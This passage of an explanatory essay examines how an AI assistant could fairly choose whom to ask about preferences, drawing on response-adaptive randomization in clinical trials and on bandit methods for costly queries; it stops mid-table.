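Asking only students is the most efficient rule, but it can be unfair for the same reason as in the hotel example: students do all the work, while nurses get most of the benefit. The developer could compensate the students. Compared with asking equal numbers of questions, the rule saves 60 points in total, which is more than enough to offset the students' 30 extra points of burden. But students are better off only if they actually receive the compensation.

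The nurses may also object to being left out, because answering questions is a burden but also lets them influence the assistant. If students and nurses want different things from a trip, 60 answers from students will produce an assistant that suits students. Medical trials have had a similar problem. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) describes how vaccine trials have historically excluded pregnant women, partly to protect the fetus. As a result, these women and their infants often went without protection against dangerous infections.

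Giving everyone the same number of questions is simple, and the developer doesn't need to know anyone's circumstances. But it doesn't account for the reasons a question can be harder for some people than for others. In this example, nurses bear three times the burden that students do.

Under the **equal burdens** rule, nurses get fewer questions because each one is harder for them. To apply it, the developer has to know how burdensome a question is for each person. People who dislike questions would have a reason to exaggerate the burden, and checking their claims would take more questions or monitoring. An equal burden can also be too much for people who get little from the result, as it was for the business travellers.

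**Burdens in proportion to benefit.** Nurses get twice the benefit here, so they take on twice the burden. The idea has some support in research ethics. Chien and colleagues cite international guidelines that call for researchers to choose participants in a way that distributes burdens and benefits fairly. But the people who benefit most sometimes have the greatest need. A wheelchair user may gain more than anyone from an assistant that can find accessible hotels, and would have to answer the most questions under this rule.

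The Nash solution, by contrast, gives nurses a smaller burden than students, even though nurses benefit more. Moving a question from a student to a nurse saves the student 1 point but takes 3 from the nurse, and the solution takes this inefficiency into account. Here, without an agreement, nobody answers and nobody gets the improved assistant.

**Random selection.** A lottery gives everyone the same chance of being asked, and nobody can avoid questions by exaggerating how busy they are. On average, everyone gets the same number of questions, but one person may get several while another gets none. Limiting how often the system can pick the same person would prevent the worst cases.

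Lotteries also produce few answers from small groups. Suppose 10% of users belong to a minority and the developer picks 192 people at random. About 19 will be from the minority, so the estimated share of that group who prefer a given option will have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Reducing this to 10 points takes about 96 answers, however large the group is. Collecting 96 answers from each group would make the estimates for both equally precise, but it would burden minority members more, since each would be nine times as likely to be asked as each majority member.

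A developer could rely on volunteers. People who choose to answer presumably don't find it too burdensome, and the developer doesn't have to estimate anyone's query cost. But too few people may volunteer. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) gives the example of someone in a team of six who could spend five hours on an improvement that would save the team 12 hours. Their own share of the saving is only two hours, so a self-interested person wouldn't do it, although the team would gain. With a million users, each person's share of the benefit from one answer is close to nothing. Volunteers may also have more free time or stronger opinions than other users, so a system that learns only from them may guess other users' preferences badly.

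For a ten-second question that reveals nothing private, random selection with a limit per person is probably good enough. The burden differs little from person to person, and measuring the differences could easily be more intrusive than the question itself. It also makes sense to pick extra people from groups whose preferences the system often gets wrong. They would answer more questions than other users, but they have the most to gain from better guesses.

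## How clinical trials adapt treatment allocation to results

In the example of the students and nurses, the developer knew in advance how hard a question was for each group. In a clinical trial, the heaviest burden is usually getting the worse treatment, and at the start nobody knows which treatment that is. Response-adaptive randomization lets researchers change the odds of being assigned to each treatment as results come in. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) review the many rules for doing this in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* and conclude that almost no general statement is true of all of them.

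### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed choosing each patient's treatment at random, with each treatment's chance of being chosen equal to the current probability that it is the best one. Statisticians now call this Thompson sampling.

Suppose four patients have received treatment A, with three successes and one failure, and four others treatment B, with one success and three failures. If every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, then after *s* successes and *f* failures the posterior weight of each rate *p* is proportional to *p*^*s*(1 − *p*)^*f*. The posterior average is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), which is 67% for A and 33% for B. The probability that A's true success rate is higher than B's is 113/126, so the ninth patient gets A with probability of about 0.90. A computer can follow this rule without calculating that probability, by drawing one success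 rate at random from each treatment's posterior and assigning the treatment with the higher draw.

That is a strong preference after eight patients. If both treatments worked half the time, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, in 29% of trials. Thall and Wathen (2007) therefore damped the rule. If *P* is the probability that A is better, the next patient gets A with probability

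*P*^*c* / [*P*^*c* + (1 − *P*)^*c*].

Setting *c* = 1 gives Thompson sampling and *c* = 0 gives equal randomization. With *c* = 1/2, which takes the square root of both probabilities, the ninth patient gets A with probability 0.75. Thall and Wathen also suggested increasing *c* during the trial by setting it to *i*/(2*n*) for patient *i* of *n*. In a trial of 200, the ninth patient would then get A with probability 0.51, and *c* would reach 1/2 only for the last patient.

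### Play-the-winner and the urn

Robbins (1952) and later Zelen (1969) studied a simpler rule, play-the-winner, which gives the next patient the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. If treatment A works 90% of the time and B works 40% of the time, a run on A lasts ten patients on average and a run on B lasts 1.7, so about 86% of patients get A in the long run.

The rule's main weakness is that it is not random. A doctor who saw the last result knows what the next patient will get, and might hold back a very sick patient until the preferred treatment comes up. The groups would then differ in how sick their patients were as well as in their treatment.

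Wei and Durham (1978) reintroduced random assignment by using an urn. In the simplest version, the urn starts with one ball for treatment A and one for treatment B. For each patient, the researchers draw a ball, assign that treatment and put the ball back. After a success they add a ball for the same treatment, and after a failure they add one for the other. Suppose the first patient gets A and it works. The urn now holds two A balls and one B, so the second patient has a 2/3 chance of getting A. If that patient gets B and it fails, the urn holds three A balls and one B, and the chance of A rises to 3/4. If the third patient then gets A and it fails, the researchers add a second B ball and the chance of A falls to 3/5.

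With many patients, the urn's allocation approaches the same 86% as play-the-winner. Both rules work without a computer or a prior, but neither was derived by calculating what would be best for anyone.

### Minimizing failures at a fixed precision

Rosenberger and colleagues (2001) began with such a calculation. Let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the success rates of the two treatments and *N*₁ and *N*₀ the numbers of patients who get them. The aim is to minimize expected failures,

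(1 − *p*₁)*N*₁ + (1 − *p*₀)*N*₀,

while holding the variance of the estimated difference between the treatments at a fixed value *C*:

*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*N*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*N*₀ = *C*.

One more patient on a treatment adds 1 − *p* expected failures and takes roughly *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*² off the variance. At the best split, the ratio of these two amounts is the same for both treatments. The factor 1 − *p* cancels, so *N* must be proportional to √*p*, and the share of patients on treatment 1 is

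√*p*₁ / (√*p*₁ + √*p*₀).

With success rates of 0.9 and 0.4, this is 60%. An older formula, Neyman allocation, minimizes the total number of patients instead, by assigning them to each treatment in proportion to √[*p*(1 − *p*)]. In this example, it gives the better treatment to only 38% of patients, because results on the worse treatment vary more and so take more patients to estimate precisely. The table compares three trials that estimate the difference equally precisely.

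| Allocation | Patients on better treatment | Patients on worse treatment | Total | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 100 | 100 | 200 | 70 |
| Fewest failures | 136 | 91 | 227 | 68 |
| Fewest patients (Neyman) | 72 | 117 | 189 | 78 |

The best possible split for patients avoids about two failures out of 70 and requires 27 more people in the trial. The gain is small because the precision requirement keeps many patients on the worse treatment under any split.

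Researchers don't know *p*₁ and *p*₀, so they have to estimate them as results arrive and steer toward the resulting target. One way is the doubly adaptive biased coin of Hu and Zhang (2004). If the target share for a treatment is ρ and its share so far is *x*, the next patient gets it with probability

ρ(ρ/*x*)^γ / [ρ(ρ/*x*)^γ + (1 − ρ)((1 − ρ)/(1 − *x*))^γ],

where a higher γ corrects deviations faster. With a target of 60%, a current share of 50% and γ = 2, the probability is 77%.

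### The Gittins index

None of these rules takes account of what a patient's result would teach. Gittins and Jones (1974) found the best policy that does, for an endless series of patients in which each success counts slightly less than the one before. Every treatment gets a score, now known as the Gittins index, and the next patient gets the treatment with the highest score. The index is the largest value, over all possible rules for when to stop using the treatment, of

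(expected discounted successes until stopping) / (expected discounted patients until stopping).

A treatment's index depends only on its own results, so one table of index values works for any number of treatments. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives values for a discount of 1% per patient. An untried treatment has an expected success rate of 0.5 but an index of 0.87, and the difference is the value of learning about it. A treatment that has worked for one patient in three has an index of 0.673, and one that has worked for five in ten has an index of 0.650. The next patient therefore gets the first of these two, which lowers their expected chance of success from 50% to 40% in exchange for more information about the less-tested treatment.

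The value of learning shrinks as a trial nears its end. In a version of the index for trials of limited length, the less-tested treatment still ranks higher with 80 patients to go, but the other treatment ranks very slightly higher with 40 to go. The last patient gets the treatment with the higher expected success rate.

Like play-the-winner, the Gittins rule uses chance only to break ties. The forward-looking Gittins index adds randomness by treating patients in small blocks. Suppose A has one success and one failure, B has three of each, and the next block is two patients. The Gittins rule would give the first patient A. The second would get A if the first treatment worked and B if it failed. Each outcome has a 50% chance, so on average 75% of the block would get A. The researchers therefore assign each of the two patients to A with probability 0.75.

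### The ECMO trial and its successors

In 1985 researchers used the randomized urn to test ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on critically ill newborns. All eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the one baby who received conventional treatment died.

The result may have been right, but it rested on a single control patient. If the treatments had been equally good and one of the 12 babies was going to die anyway, the chance that this baby was the control would be one in 12, by a simple count. The lopsided split was not unusual either. Suppose an urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and one treatment always works while the other always fails, so that every result adds a ball for the successful treatment. There is then a 32% chance that at most one of the first 12 patients gets the failing treatment.

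A second ECMO trial followed, this time with fixed probabilities. According to Robertson and colleagues, the controversy largely kept response-adaptive randomization out of clinical trials for the next 20 years and slowed research on adaptive designs in general. They object that critics still cite the first trial against all response-adaptive methods, even though it tested only one rule on 12 patients and did not guarantee a minimum number of controls. A 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine used the same urn but began with a period that ensured enough control patients.

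The method returned in large trials that use forms of Thompson sampling. I-SPY 2 tests several breast cancer drugs at once. It calculates posteriors separately for tumours with different biological markers and uses them to set the assignment probabilities, so a drug can become more likely to be assigned to one type of patient and less likely to be assigned to another. Drugs that do well "graduate", others drop out, and new ones take their place. REMAP-CAP, a trial of treatments for pneumonia caught outside hospital, also adjusts its probabilities as results come in, and its investigators adapted it to COVID-19 during the pandemic.

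These trials showed that hospitals can run response-adaptive randomization at scale. They are weaker evidence that it helps patients, because it was only one part of each design. Robertson and colleagues say the main feature of I-SPY 2 was arguably how it graduated and dropped drugs, and a trial could do that with equal randomization.

### Power against patient benefit

The most common statistical objection is that adaptation lowers power, the probability that a trial detects a real difference of a given size. The size of the smaller group mainly limits how precise a comparison can be, and the allocation rules that are best for patients assign the fewest of them to the worse treatment.

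Villar and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials, each with 148 patients and two treatments with success rates of 30% and 50%. Under "current best guess" in the table, each patient gets the treatment with the higher expected success rate at that moment. The Thompson rule is the damped version in which *c* grows.

| Rule | Share on better treatment | Successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 50% | 59.2 | 80.9% |
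| Thompson sampling, damped | 69% | 64.9 | 79.5% |
| UCB | 72% | 66.0 | 79.9% |
| Current best guess | 78% | 67.8 | 22.8% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36.4% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 100% | 74.0 | – |

The Gittins index produced 11 more successes than equal randomization, four short of the maximum, but the trial would usually have failed to show which treatment was better because, on average, only 19 patients received the worse one. Allocating patients by the current best guess produced fewer successes than the Gittins index and was even less likely to show which treatment was better, because this method can abandon the better treatment after a few unlucky results and never return to it.

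Damped Thompson sampling produced nearly six more successes than equal randomization and had 1.4 points less power, but this difference understates the loss of power. When the two treatments were equal, its trials declared a difference 6.6% of the time, compared with 5.2% for equal randomization. A test that gives more false positives also detects more real effects, so a stricter test would have lowered its power somewhat.

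Adaptation can also distort the estimates of how well treatments work. Under the Gittins rule, the average estimate of the worse treatment's success rate was 23%, but the true rate was 30%. The rule stops using a treatment that does badly by chance early on, so no later patients correct the low estimate, whereas it keeps using one that does well by chance, and the estimate then falls toward the true rate.

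Robertson and colleagues reply that only some allocation rules lose power. They cite simulations by Rosenberger and Hu (2004) in which the doubly adaptive biased coin, aimed at the fewest failures, was always at least as powerful as equal randomization and had fewer expected failures. The result for power can't hold for all success rates, though. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.4 and 200 patients, the rule aims to give 60% of patients the better treatment, and the estimated difference in success rates then has 14% more variance than with equal groups.

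The case for adaptation is stronger when a trial has three or more treatments, because moving patients away from a poor one leaves more for the comparisons that matter. In simulations of three-treatment trials, the same kind of rule had 2 to 4 percentage points more power than equal randomization. But power here meant the chance of detecting any difference among the treatments, and the same rules can be worse at showing that one particular treatment beats the control. Wathen and Thall (2017) found that several common adaptive rules were much less likely than equal randomization to pick out superior treatments in a five-treatment trial. As a compromise, Villar and colleagues propose keeping a fixed share of patients in the control group and using a bandit rule to divide the rest among the new treatments. They report that this overcomes the problem of low power.

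### When the worse treatment gets more patients

Allocation rules that respond to early results can assign more patients to the worse treatment, even though they are promoted as better for participants. Thall and colleagues simulated two-treatment trials of up to 200 patients and found that Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one.

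Robertson and colleagues ran their own simulation with a wider set of rules, success rates of 25% and 35%, and no early stopping. The table shows their results for 200 patients. A "large imbalance" means more than 20 extra patients on the worse treatment.

| Rule | Average extra patients on better treatment | Chance of large imbalance toward worse | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization, by coin toss | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
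| Equal randomization, in balanced blocks | 0 | 0% | 60 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Thompson, square-root damping | 74 | 8.5% | 64 |
| Thompson, *c* growing during trial | 50 | 3.8% | 63 |
| Forward-looking Gittins, blocks of 10 | 115 | 10.0% | 66 |
| Randomized urn | 14 | 1.1% | 61 |
| Biased coin, fewest failures | 17 | 0.3% | 61 |

So the 43% figure is far from typical. A coin toss can also produce a large imbalance by luck, and it was more likely to do so than any of the adaptive rules when the better treatment's success rate was above about 40%. But researchers who worry about imbalance can eliminate the risk by assigning patients in balanced blocks. The adaptive rules that almost never produce one barely adapt, and they gain about one extra success per 200 patients.

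Thompson sampling can also do much worse than its average result. In the worst 2.5% of its trials, it gave the inferior treatment to 191 or more of the 200 patients. That means about nine fewer successes than with equal groups, whereas on average Thompson sampling produced five more. With 654 patients, enough for equal randomization to have 80% power, the average gain was 24 successes and the chance of a comparable imbalance fell to 4.2%.

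### Time trends and late results

Patients who join a trial in its second year may be healthier than those who joined in the first, or may receive better general care. Equal randomization means this affects both groups alike, but an adaptive rule can assign more of the later patients to one treatment, making it look better even when both treatments work equally well.

Suppose two treatments are equally effective, and 40% of patients on either one recover in the first half of a trial and 60% in the second. The first 50 patients are split evenly, and ten of the 25 in each group recover. Because of some chance result, the allocation rule then gives treatment A to 40 of the next 50 patients. Of these, 24 recover, as do six of the ten on B. Overall, 34 of 65 patients (52%) recover on A and 16 of 35 (46%) on B, and A looks better only because a larger share of its patients were treated in the second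 half.

Robertson and colleagues describe 2018 simulations by Villar and colleagues in which the success rate rose by up to 24 percentage points over a trial of 100 patients. With the forward-looking Gittins rule, the share of false positives grew from 5% without a trend to almost 25% with the steepest trend. With a Thall and Wathen rule, it grew from about 9% to almost 15%, and with the fewest-failures rule it stayed just above 5% throughout. A trend has to be large to increase false positives seriously, but large trends are plausible in an epidemic or in a trial that runs for many years.

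Researchers can correct for this by comparing patients only with others from the same period. In the example above, A and B have identical recovery rates within each half. Researchers can also use a re-randomization test, in which they keep every patient's result as it was, rerun the allocation rule thousands of times on a computer, and count how often the rerun produces a difference at least as large as the real one. If the treatments are equal, the results would have been the same under any assignment, so the test remains valid even with a trend. However, the re-randomization test can detect real effects much less often than a standard test, and Korn and Freidlin found that block-by-block comparison can require more patients and put a larger share of them on the worse treatment.

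Late results are a more basic obstacle. If recruitment takes two years and patients' outcomes take five to appear, researchers have no results to adapt to while they are still assigning treatments. They can sometimes use an early sign of the outcome instead, as the fluoxetine trial did, though it may turn out to predict the outcome poorly. In simulations of the urn and biased-coin rules, delays cause almost no loss of power as long as more than 60% of results are in by the time recruitment ends.

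### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to start with equal randomization and adapt only after a set number of patients. This prevents the first few results from deciding the trial, as they could in the ECMO study. One acute stroke trial used equal allocation in its first stage, balanced the groups' characteristics in its second, and adapted allocation to results only in its third.

Researchers can also set a minimum probability for each treatment. If the minimum is 20%, each treatment gets at least 40 of 200 patients on average. This helps keep enough patients in each group for a reliable comparison, and it means a treatment that does badly early on by chance continues to be tested. It also limits the benefit to patients, since about a fifth of them will get the worse treatment even when the evidence against it is strong.

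Stopping a trial early also reduces the number of patients on the worse treatment. The researchers keep equal randomization but check the results at planned points and end the trial if the evidence is strong enough. The FDA, the US drug regulator, estimates in its 2019 guidance on adaptive designs that one check at the halfway point reduces the number of patients in a trial by roughly 15% on average, if the treatment works as well as the researchers hoped. Each check adds another opportunity for a false positive, so the threshold has to be stricter than for a single test. Stopping early also leaves less evidence about side effects and tends to exaggerate the benefit, because trials stop when their results look unusually good.

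Thall and colleagues prefer early stopping with fixed probabilities to response-adaptive randomization in most trials that mainly aim to compare treatments. Robertson and colleagues think it is still unclear how the two compare when researchers choose each design well. A trial can also both adjust its probabilities and stop early.

### Counting future patients

How much statistical power is worth giving up depends on how many future patients the trial's results will affect. Statisticians call these patients and the trial's participants together the patient horizon. Nearly all patients with common heart disease are outside the trial, but a large share of patients with a rare childhood cancer may be in it.

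A rough calculation from Villar and colleagues' figures assumes that doctors switch to the better treatment, which works 50% of the time, only if the trial detects the difference. Otherwise they stay with the one that works 30% of the time. The Gittins rule gives 11 more successes within the trial than equal randomization does. But it is 44.5 percentage points less likely to detect the difference, so it loses 0.445 × 0.2 = 0.089 successes for each later patient. After about 124 later patients, the loss is greater than the gain. With 10,000 later patients, equal randomization is ahead by almost 880 successes.

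For damped Thompson sampling, the break-even point is about 2,000 later patients, or fewer if we allow for its higher rate of false positives. Doctors may also not wait for a statistically significant result before changing treatments. If they adopted whichever treatment had done better in the trial, the lost statistical power would matter less and adaptive rules would look better over a longer horizon.

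Researchers rarely know the horizon precisely, because a better treatment may appear next year. Knowing its order of magnitude would often be enough to choose between designs, yet Robertson and colleagues find that people planning trials almost never take the horizon into account.

### Where regulators stand

The FDA's 2019 guidance is fairly permissive about response-adaptive randomization. It calls the arguments in favour controversial, but accepts that the method does not generally increase false positives if researchers analyse the results appropriately. It adds that the method works best when outcomes appear quickly.

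A newer draft is more cautious. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, endorsed it for consultation in June 2025, and the US version is FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The draft applies mainly to confirmatory trials, the late-stage trials that support a drug's approval. The main problem it raises is time trends. Another is that shifting patients toward the more effective treatment could leave too little evidence about one that is slightly less effective but safer.

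The draft allows the method but would require researchers to specify the rule in advance, justify it and explain how they will deal with trends. One approach it describes is to change the probabilities only once or a few times and combine the results from each stage using weights fixed beforehand. The company running the trial should not help change the probabilities, because anyone who knows the rule and sees the new probabilities can work out which treatment is ahead. The draft also discourages rules that make the next assignment predictable, such as the original play-the-winner rule.

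Drug companies and European industry groups object that the draft ICH E20 guideline requires more justification for adaptive designs than for conventional ones, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*. In June 2026 the ICH assembly adopted a different guideline, on good clinical practice, and set its next meeting for November 17 and 18, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. Existing regional guidance, including the FDA's from 2019, remains valid until ICH adopts a final version of E20.

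Thompson sampling and the Gittins index both use posteriors, so guidance on Bayesian statistics is also relevant. FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) would let a trial count as a success if the posterior probability of a real benefit exceeds a threshold *c*. For complex adaptive designs, researchers can simulate many trials of a treatment that doesn't work and raise *c* until no more than 2.5% of them succeed. This process would detect a rule that gives too many false positives even without a trend, as the Thall and Wathen rule did in the 2018 simulations. But it covers only the conditions that researchers think to simulate, so a trend steeper than any they tried could still push the error rate above 2.5%.

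## Applying clinical trial rules to questions about preferences

A trial rule such as Thompson sampling needs treatments to choose between and results to learn from. In a system that asks people for their preferences, several things can serve as the treatments.

| What varies | Example | A good result | Cost of a bad assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action taken for the user | Booking an aisle or a window seat by default | The user keeps the booking | A worse seat, or the work of changing it |
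| The form of the question | Two plans to compare, or an open question | The answer leads to a booking the user keeps | A harder question, or an answer that doesn't help |
| The person asked | A student or a nurse | The answer improves later predictions | Effort from someone who finds the question harder |

Varying the system's action is closest to a real trial. Every traveller gets some seat, just as every patient gets some treatment, and the system can learn without asking questions, by seeing whether travellers change their seats.

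Researchers have also varied the way they ask. In *Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice*, Kasy and Sautmann (2021) looked for the best way to enrol rice farmers in Odisha, India, in a farming advice service. Every farmer got an automated call with the same enrolment questions. The calls came in the morning or the evening, with a text message an hour before, a day before or not at all, for six versions in all. PxD reports, under the same title, that it drew phone numbers in waves of 600 from a list of 10,000, so results from one wave could set the chance of getting each version in the next.

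If respondents take the place of treatments, the rule chooses which respondent to ask, just as Freedman and colleagues' system chooses among its teachers.

### Being asked is a burden in itself

A patient who gets the better treatment in a trial has usually lost little by taking part, but a question takes effort to answer even when both the question and the answer are as good as possible. The developer can also choose not to ask, an option that trialists lack. This requires no effort from anyone, but the system may then learn nothing about what people want.

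The vaccine simulation by Freedman and colleagues shows how attractive that option can look. A strategy that vaccinated people at random and never tested anyone for infection earned slightly more than their system, probably because the tests were expensive, but it did not identify which vaccine worked best.

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, prove that several standard rules fail when questions have a cost. Their model is abstract, but we can picture an agent that sends someone one article at a time from a choice of 16 sources. Each source has an unknown probability φ of producing a long article rather than a short one, and the person has an unknown liking θ for long articles from that source. A long article earns θ and a short one earns 1 − θ, so the expected reward from a source is

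φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ).

The agent sees whether each article is long or short but never sees the reward. To learn a source's θ, it has to use a turn to ask about that source, and asking has a reward of −1. At the start, every value of φ and θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

Every source earns a reward between 0 and 1, while a question earns a negative reward, so asking is never the best immediate action and an agent that uses Thompson sampling never asks. A smaller penalty wouldn't change this, because even a reward of −0.01 is worse than the reward for any article.

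Without answers, the agent doesn't know which article length the person likes, so the expected reward from every source stays at 1/2 however many articles it sends. The best of 16 sources would give a reward of about 0.80 on average, so the agent's regret grows by about 0.3 per turn for as long as it runs.

Asking at fixed intervals has the same flaw. An agent that asks once every 100 turns loses at least 1 point per 100 turns forever, even long after the answers stop being useful. An agent that asks only during a first phase of fixed length may settle on the wrong source and never find out.

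These results concern an unlimited running time. They show that no single length for the first phase works well for every horizon, but a developer who knows roughly how long a system will run can choose a suitable length. Once something else has determined that the agent will ask, Thompson sampling can still choose between two forms of question.

### Information-directed sampling

Jeon and Van Roy's alternative is information-directed sampling, a method that Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014. At each turn, the agent chooses the probabilities of its actions so as to minimise

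(expected regret)² / (information gained).

Regret here includes only the current turn, and the information is about φ and θ. An action with a low reward can therefore be worth taking if the agent learns enough from it.

Suppose the agent has sent many articles but has never asked a question. Sending another has an expected regret of 0.3 and yields 0.01 units of information, a ratio of 0.09/0.01 = 9. Asking has an expected regret of 1.8, because the agent pays 1 and gives up the 0.8 that the best source would have earned. It yields 0.2 units, a ratio of 16.2. Neither is the best choice. If the agent asks with probability *q*, the ratio is

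(0.3 + 1.5*q*)² / (0.01 + 0.19*q*),

which is lowest, at about 7, when *q* is about 9.5%. The agent usually sends an article and sometimes asks.

Once the agent knows the person fairly well, sending an article has an expected regret of 0.05 and yields 0.005 units, while asking a question still has an expected regret of about 1.8 and yields only 0.02 units. The ratio is lowest when *q* is 0, so the agent stops asking. It can start again if it becomes less sure of its choice.

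For *T* turns and |*A*| actions, counting questions as actions, Jeon and Van Roy prove that the regret is at most

√(33 ln(4*T*)) × |*A*|^(3/4) × *T*^(3/4).

This grows more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per turn approaches zero. However, the bound is very loose. With 16 sources and 16 possible questions, roughly four trillion turns must pass before it guarantees that the agent will do better than one that never asks.

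Jeon and Van Roy's experiment is more encouraging. They compared information-directed sampling with two agents that explored first, on ten randomly generated problems with 16 options each. One agent tried every option 100 times before acting on what it had learned, and the other tried every option 500 times. Even so, these agents often failed to identify the best option, and their regret kept growing in proportion to time. With information-directed sampling, regret grew more slowly, roughly with the square root of time.

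That is good evidence that the method can work in this model, but the two methods it was compared with were easy to beat because they asked as many questions about hopeless options as about promising ones. The simulated person also answered according to fixed probabilities, so the test left out fatigue, and answers about one source gave no information about another.

### Paying to see each reward

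In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study a similar problem in which every action earns a reward, but the agent sees the reward only if it pays a fee *c*. For example, an assistant could book a hotel and then decide whether to ask the user how the stay was. The fee makes this harder than an ordinary bandit problem.

As in the example of the budget and business travellers, an agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell apart two options that differ by Δ. In an ordinary bandit problem, it loses about 1/Δ while learning. With a fee of *c* per observation, it loses about *c*/Δ². An agent that never learns may lose Δ in each of *n* rounds, or *n*Δ in total. The worst case is the Δ at which the agent loses as much by learning as by never learning. Without a fee, this Δ is about 1/√*n* and the loss is about √*n*. With a fee, it is about (*c*/*n*)^(1/3) and the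 loss is about *c*^(1/3) *n*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the loss is about 1,000 without a fee and 10,000 with a fee of 1.

When the agent knows how many rounds remain, the best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If asking isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile next round either, because the agent will know no more and will have less time to use the answer. This argument fails in Jeon and Van Roy's model, where the agent keeps learning about the sources even when it doesn't ask, and may discover a reason to ask later.

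Deciding when to stop observing is hard because an agent that looks only one observation ahead tends to stop too early. Krueger and colleagues propose estimating how many observations it would take for the second-best option to overtake the leader. The agent continues only if the total cost of those observations is less than the expected loss from stopping now, multiplied by a constant that the developer chooses.

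Suppose the constant is 1, the agent would need 20 observations at a fee of 1 each, and settling now would lose an expected 0.01 per round. With 10,000 rounds left, the expected loss is 100, which is more than the 20 in fees, so the agent should keep paying. With 1,000 rounds left, the expected loss is only 10, so it should stop. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with fees of 2 and 50, this method was never quite the best but did reasonably well at both. Methods that ignored the fee sometimes did badly.

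Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025), the agent considers each situation's features and can pay to learn about options it didn't choose, as if it could ask a guest how they would have liked another hotel. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (2021) replaces the fee with a fixed number of queries, because the cost of a query often can't feasibly be expressed in the same units as the reward. The method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) asks one user to compare pairs of replies. The developer sets how close the final choice should be to the best reply, and allowing a larger gap reduces the number of questions.

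### How many people to ask

These methods mostly deal with one person whose answers improve that person's own results. If a few people's answers improve a system for many others, the developer also has to decide how many people to ask.

Let *N* be the number of people who will benefit and *c* the query cost for each person asked. Suppose that after *m* answers, each beneficiary has an expected loss of *v*/*m* because the system still doesn't know exactly what suits people. The total cost is then

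*cm* + *Nv*/*m*.

Asking one more person adds *c* and reduces the beneficiaries' total loss by about *Nv*/*m*². The total is lowest when these are equal, which gives

*m* = √(*Nv*/*c*).

The loss falls as 1/*m* in two common cases. If the system sets a number to the average of *m* answers, the expected squared error of that average is proportional to 1/*m*. If it chooses between two options, it usually chooses correctly unless the options differ by less than about 1/√*m*. The probability that they are that close is proportional to 1/√*m*, and so is the loss from a wrong choice when they are, so the expected loss is proportional to 1/*m*.

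Suppose *N* is 10,000, *c* is 1 and *v* is 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no answer (counted as 1 or 0) when people are evenly split. The developer should ask √2,500 = 50 people. Their burden is 50 points and the beneficiaries' remaining loss is also 50, for a total of 100. Asking half or twice as many people would raise the total only to 125, so a rough estimate of *v* and *c* is good enough. With a million beneficiaries, the best number rises to 500, but that is only 0.05% of the population, down from 0.5%.

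Old records may already give the system some information about people's preferences. If those records are as informative as *k* answers, the loss is *v*/(*m* + *k*) and the developer needs to ask *k* fewer people. With *k* = 5, the developer should ask 45 people instead of 50, and nobody if there are 100 beneficiaries or fewer.

In *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) prove that for large populations the best trial size grows with the square root of the number of patients who stand to benefit. In one of their examples, there are 100 patients, the standard treatment works half the time, and the new treatment's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The best trial gives nine of them the new treatment. In an example in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, a trial isn't worth running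 for a population below 3,000.

Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, derive an upper limit on the size of a test that needs no estimate of *v*. From a population of *N* people, researchers choose a test group of *m*, give each of two options to half of the group, and then give everyone else the option that did better. The only harm considered is that some people get the worse option. When results are very noisy, the test improves the chance of choosing correctly by an amount proportional to √*m*, and *N* − *m* people benefit, so the total benefit is proportional to (*N* − *m*)√*m*, which is largest at *m* = *N*/3. The best test is smaller when results are clearer, so it never includes more than a third of the population. If taking part is also a burden, that is another reason to keep the test small.

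Most people who run clinical trials would consider these samples too small, since fifty yes-or-no answers leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But the aim here is a good decision rather than proof, and *Test & Roll* (2018) shows that when the population is limited, small marketing tests can have a substantial benefit even if they will never reach statistical significance.

### An adaptive rule for two question formats

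The developer can use a trial rule to decide how to ask. Suppose a travel assistant could show people two plans and ask which they prefer (format A), or ask an open question about what matters to them on the trip (format B). Format A has a query cost of 1 point, and format B has a cost of 2. A booking that the user keeps is worth 10 points.

If a format leads to a kept booking with probability *p*, its expected value is 10*p* − 1 for A and 10*p* − 2 for B. The open question is therefore better only if its success rate is more than 10 percentage points higher. The developer has decided to ask 160 people and fixes these rules before starting:

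1. In a burn-in period, 20 people get each format at random.
2. After each round of 40, the system calculates the probability *P* that B is better once query costs are subtracted. It then sets B's share of the next round from *P*, using Thall and Wathen's square-root damping.
3. Neither format's share can fall below 20%.
4. Each person gets at most one question during the test, even if they declined to answer it.

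The table follows the rule through four rounds with invented results. The probabilities start from a uniform prior for each success rate.

| Round | Kept bookings with A | Kept bookings with B | Chance that B is better after costs | B's share of next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
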